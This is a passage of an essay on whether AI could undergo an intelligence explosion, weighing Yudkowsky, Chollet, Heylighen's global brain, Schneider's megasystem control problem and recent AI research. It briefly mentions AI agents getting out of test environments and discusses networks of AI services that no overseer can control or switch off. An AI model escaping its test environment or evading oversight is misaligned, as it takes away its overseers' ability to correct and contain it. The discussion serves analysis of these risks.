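Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule that always gives 73 per cent is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for the other coins. A person is more general still, and quickly notices when heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. Yudkowsky accepted that every learner needs some experience of its environment, but denied that it must need enough to slow an AI down much.

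This is also a fair reply to Heylighen, who does not specify how much interaction with the world is enough. Yudkowsky's main example, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case, because a computer can reproduce the whole game exactly.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples bears more directly on the global brain. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show how poorly human brains combine when only speech connects them. One game is weak evidence, and choosing a chess move is hard to divide into parts, but the game does show that large numbers and an Internet connection aren't always enough to beat one expert.

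Yudkowsky addressed bottlenecks by asking what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers available but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. If only the computers became a thousand times faster, he put the gain at no more than fivefold. In a simple model where the steps of the work happen one after another, a 50-fold gain means that about 2 per cent of the work still runs at the old speed, and a fivefold gain means that about 20 per cent does. Much of the disagreement is about how large this share is. Chollet and Heylighen would expect it to be large, since they think intelligence depends on so much outside the brain, but neither measured it.

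Chollet's essay also counts against Heylighen. It locates intelligence in civilisation but claims that civilisation's problem-solving has improved only at a steady, linear pace, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before. If so, the network should not make a leap in intelligence either. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the pace of recent science, which he blamed on human bureaucracies, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that individual intelligence rarely decides much by itself, but thought science was speeding up because its results become tools for further research. Quantum physics, for example, helps people build computers, whose simulations then help them do physics.

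Barak's position is close to the one Heylighen held in 2007, when he expected that kind of feedback to end in a singularity. By 2011 Heylighen was predicting an S-curve, and Chollet also accepted that self-improving systems tend to follow either a straight line or an S-curve. An S-curve can level off just above present abilities or very far above them, and it is hard to tell which from the early part of the curve.

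## 2017 to 2026: how AI systems have tested the argument, and newer versions of it

### Self-play in a closed world

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look further ahead. The network then learned from the search's choices and the results of the games, which improved the next search. AlphaZero became stronger than any person at all three games without studying human games.

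This was a closed process, yet the improvement continued far beyond the human level. It has to end somewhere, because chess has a finite number of positions. Heylighen had reasonably exempted games from his argument, since a computer can reproduce them exactly.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, suggests how far such an exemption might reach. The researchers warn of an "evaluation problem", in which self-improvement may stall if AI systems produce work faster than anything can reliably judge it. If they are right, a closed system can keep improving as long as it contains a good test of success. Chess has such a test, and so does mathematics when a program can check every step of a proof, but medicine doesn't, because a new drug has to work in real patients.

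AlphaZero improved only by learning from its own games, while its basic design stayed fixed. Chalmers's argument depends on AI systems designing better AI systems, and self-play at chess is not evidence of that.

### What language models learned without bodies

Heylighen expected an AI without a body to remain a narrow puzzle-solver that could not manipulate people. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude have no bodies, but they are not isolated. They learn from enormous amounts of human-written text, as one would expect from his point about Watson. He seems to have underestimated how much they could learn from text.

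Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far a standard estimate of the number of primes can stray from the true count. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. Heylighen could still call this puzzle-solving, and Chalmers's pure thinker could also prove theorems.

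Persuasion is a harder case for Heylighen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked AI models and people to change strangers' minds about British policy questions. The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The AI's lead over the debaters vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, so the lead came mainly from delivering more information. All the conversations were in writing, where an AI's lack of a body matters least.

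AI agents have also got out of test environments, though these were not sealed systems of the kind Heylighen had in mind.

### AI research done by AI

It is still unclear whether self-improvement will fade, as Heylighen expected. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, for instance by making coding faster, but there is no historical precedent for predicting what comes next. The gains could grow explosively or fade fairly quickly. Even AI systems that did research at superhuman speed would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

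How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work it can take over. If the rest of the work took as long as before, an AI that did a quarter of it instantly would make research only about 1.33 times as fast, while one that did 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, by the same arithmetic as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about faster researchers.

None of this tests Heylighen's argument about closed systems, since AI laboratories constantly take in money, chips, data and new staff. Genewein and colleagues' estimates give a sense of how much this matters. They estimate that each year the computing power available for a fixed amount of money grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. These factors multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. An AI cut off from outside resources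 could only improve its algorithms. At constant rates, that would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold over a decade, compared with ten-billion-fold from all three factors.

It is also uncertain how much the extra computing power increases ability. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, progress is exponential. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount of ability, even tenfold growth every year produces only linear progress.

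### Do people still add anything?

Heylighen's claim that people and machines together stay ahead of machines alone has mixed support. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

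Learning from a stronger AI doesn't necessarily help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect on opinion rose by one point, which could be chance, and they remained about four points behind the AI.

People and AI can still complement each other in research, as they did in the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

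The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found weaken Heylighen's argument less than they seem to, because a network can leave a task entirely to AI when AI does it better. But someone or something has to recognize which tasks those are, and if AI keeps improving, people will be the better choice for fewer of them.

### Schneider's global brain

Language models have also given the idea of a global brain new supporters, some of whom are much less hopeful than Heylighen. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, builds her argument from four premises:

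1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. One or more hyperintelligent systems form a global brain, an adaptive system with an integrated presence across the Internet, which includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to it as nodes that both send and receive information.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people become part of a global brain.

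Schneider concludes that connected people do become part of one. A hyperintelligent system may be superintelligent, or it may be what she calls a savant, far better than people at some things and worse at others. The language models she knew could write ten pages in seconds but also invented facts, so she considers the first premise already true.

She also thinks the third is true, but not because of brain implants. A camera filming a beach only sends information. But when someone scrolls through a social media feed, every pause and tap sends information, and the feed changes in response, which changes what the person does next.

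Schneider is unsure about the second premise, but in January 2025 she expected it to become true within five to ten years if it was not true already. Part of the difficulty is that governments may run secret systems that draw on public ones, so a global brain could exist without most people knowing. This possibility makes the premise hard to test, because failing to find a global brain would be only weak evidence against it.

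Schneider's version improves on Heylighen's in one respect, because it looks for services that share data and respond to one another, such as Google's search, maps and email. Heylighen counted everything connected to the Internet, including cameras and delivery vans that have no effect on one another. Schneider allows for several global brains, perhaps each built around one company's services, and does not claim that the whole Internet is one intelligence.

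However, Schneider's conclusion is weaker than Heylighen's. Heylighen expected people to contribute understanding and judgement, but in Schneider's argument a person can be part of the global brain merely by supplying data and reacting to what the system returns. Her argument therefore gives no reason to think that the system's intelligence depends on people.

Schneider calls the older view utopian because its supporters, including Heylighen and Goertzel, did not foresee AI systems with the wrong aims, attacks on computer networks, or social media bubbles. This is not entirely fair to Heylighen, who by 2013 was warning about ideas that spread like parasites and failures that set off others. But he treated these mostly as disorders that a global immune system could deal with, whereas Schneider traces some of the harm to how companies make money.

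Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, and emotional material keeps them there. Schneider cites research that people remember frightening or upsetting information especially well, and argues that a constant stream of it strengthens the beliefs they already hold. A chatbot that knows a user personally could do this more effectively. She fears that people will gradually lose agency as they come to rely on such chatbots for advice and company, even though the chatbots make errors.

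This is a serious problem for Heylighen's account of how the network gets its values. PageRank learns from links that people mostly made for their own reasons, but a feed learns from choices it helped to produce. If someone starts clicking on more angry posts, that may reflect the feed's influence more than what the person cares about.

Schneider does not think a global brain has to be bad. One that respected privacy might warn of natural disasters and disease outbreaks. But a government could use the same sensors to watch its citizens.

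### Who controls a network of AI services?

Even if every company made its own AI safe, the combined system might not be. Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem, a term from her earlier work with Kyle Kilian. Different and often competing organisations build the AI services, and each can test and correct only its own. When the services interact, they may do things that none of their makers intended. Schneider writes that studying one chatbot to predict the network is like studying a single bird to explain a flock. No company or government has authority over the whole network.

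She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The teams learned to stockpile objects to keep an advantage over their opponents, without being told to. This shows that competition can produce unplanned strategies. It is weaker evidence about separate commercial services, because one organisation built and trained both teams, and they had a single game to win.

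The system is also hard to find. The same app can pass data to several networks that each use the data differently, and some of these networks may be secret. Schneider points out that even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. A regulator who wanted to switch off a harmful network might not know which parts belonged to it.

Schneider and Heylighen both rely on coordination that nobody planned, but Schneider sees no reason to count on it to serve most people's interests.

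### A plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are closer to Heylighen's optimism, although they do not cite him. They think the coming explosion will be "plural, social", and that the usual picture of the singularity, in which one mind lifts itself to godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong. They expect billions of people to work alongside many more AI agents in changing combinations. One person might direct a hundred agents in the morning and share one agent with a hundred colleagues in the afternoon.

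Their case is partly historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that no member understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without grasping what the accounts did for the economy. They argue that language models continue this sequence because the models learn from the record of people communicating with one another.

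The history is persuasive about people, who could get much beyond what one person could do only by working in groups. Nobody can double the size of their brain or copy their memories into a colleague, but AI developers can enlarge a model or run thousands of copies of it. Groups may still be the better method for AI, though the history does not show that they are the only one.

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment that two of them ran with others. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models. Another AI then looked for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and tried to reconcile conflicting ideas much more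 often than the ordinary models, even when they wrote no more text.

To test whether this helped, Kim and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also made the model check its work and abandon failed approaches more often, which probably explains part of the gain.

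They then trained an even smaller model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and its output began to include self-questioning and objections, though neither was rewarded. A version first trained on examples of several characters solving problems together learned faster than one first trained on the same solutions written as monologues. After 40 rounds of training, the first was about 38 per cent accurate and the second about 28 per cent.

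Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure causally accounts for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments that changed the models' behaviour used small models and mostly one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and the results for the large models are correlations.

The experiment also supports Heylighen less than it may seem to, because every voice in these conversations comes from the same model. If one model can get the benefit of a debate by writing both sides, it has less need of other minds, human or artificial. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such a model is simulating a group or a single mind imagining a group.

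Evans and colleagues propose keeping AI safe through what they call institutional alignment. They compare the standard method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Courts and markets manage large numbers of people through roles and rules. A judge's duties, for example, stay the same whoever holds the office. AI agents could have similar roles, with some checking others. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

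This partly answers Schneider's control problem. It suits cases where a government knows which system to inspect and can compel its owner to cooperate. It helps less with a network that crosses borders and has no clear owner, because the courts and markets in the comparison depend on authorities that can enforce their rules.

### Collectives as one route among four

Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single dominant AI may lead to policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist. *From AGI to ASI* is less certain. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

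- Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data.
- They discover a substantially different way of building AI.
- Many AI agents form a collective that is more capable than any of them.
- AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. For example, a collective of agents might do AI research, and the resulting models might make the collective more capable. Evidence that collectives matter is therefore not evidence against recursive self-improvement.

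The third route resembles Heylighen's, but the network is made up mainly of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated companies, and markets in which agents buy and sell one another's services. Such agents could exchange information far faster than people can. An AI running a company might be able to talk to ten thousand employees directly, whereas a person can't and needs layers of managers. On this account, people could be the slowest part of the network, the opposite of the role Heylighen gave them.

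A lack of variety may weaken a collective of AI agents, though. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but many AI agents are copies of the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues note that today's AI groups often gain from doing many things at once rather than from real specialisation. They leave open whether near-identical agents can match the benefits of a varied group. If such agents cannot, people might remain useful because they differ from AI, even after it surpasses them at most individual tasks.

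The report counts a system as superintelligent only if it would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Such a system could itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the contrast between a single AI and a collective partly disappears.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an AI as superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They decided against this definition, partly because people would still have to use such an AI to produce results they found worthwhile. But it is a useful test of Heylighen's claim that the network stays ahead. In the invented example where people contribute a constant 100 units and AI's contribution doubles each year from 1, people supply less than 1 per cent of the network's ability by year 14. The network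 is then still ahead of AI alone, but by too little to matter for most purposes.
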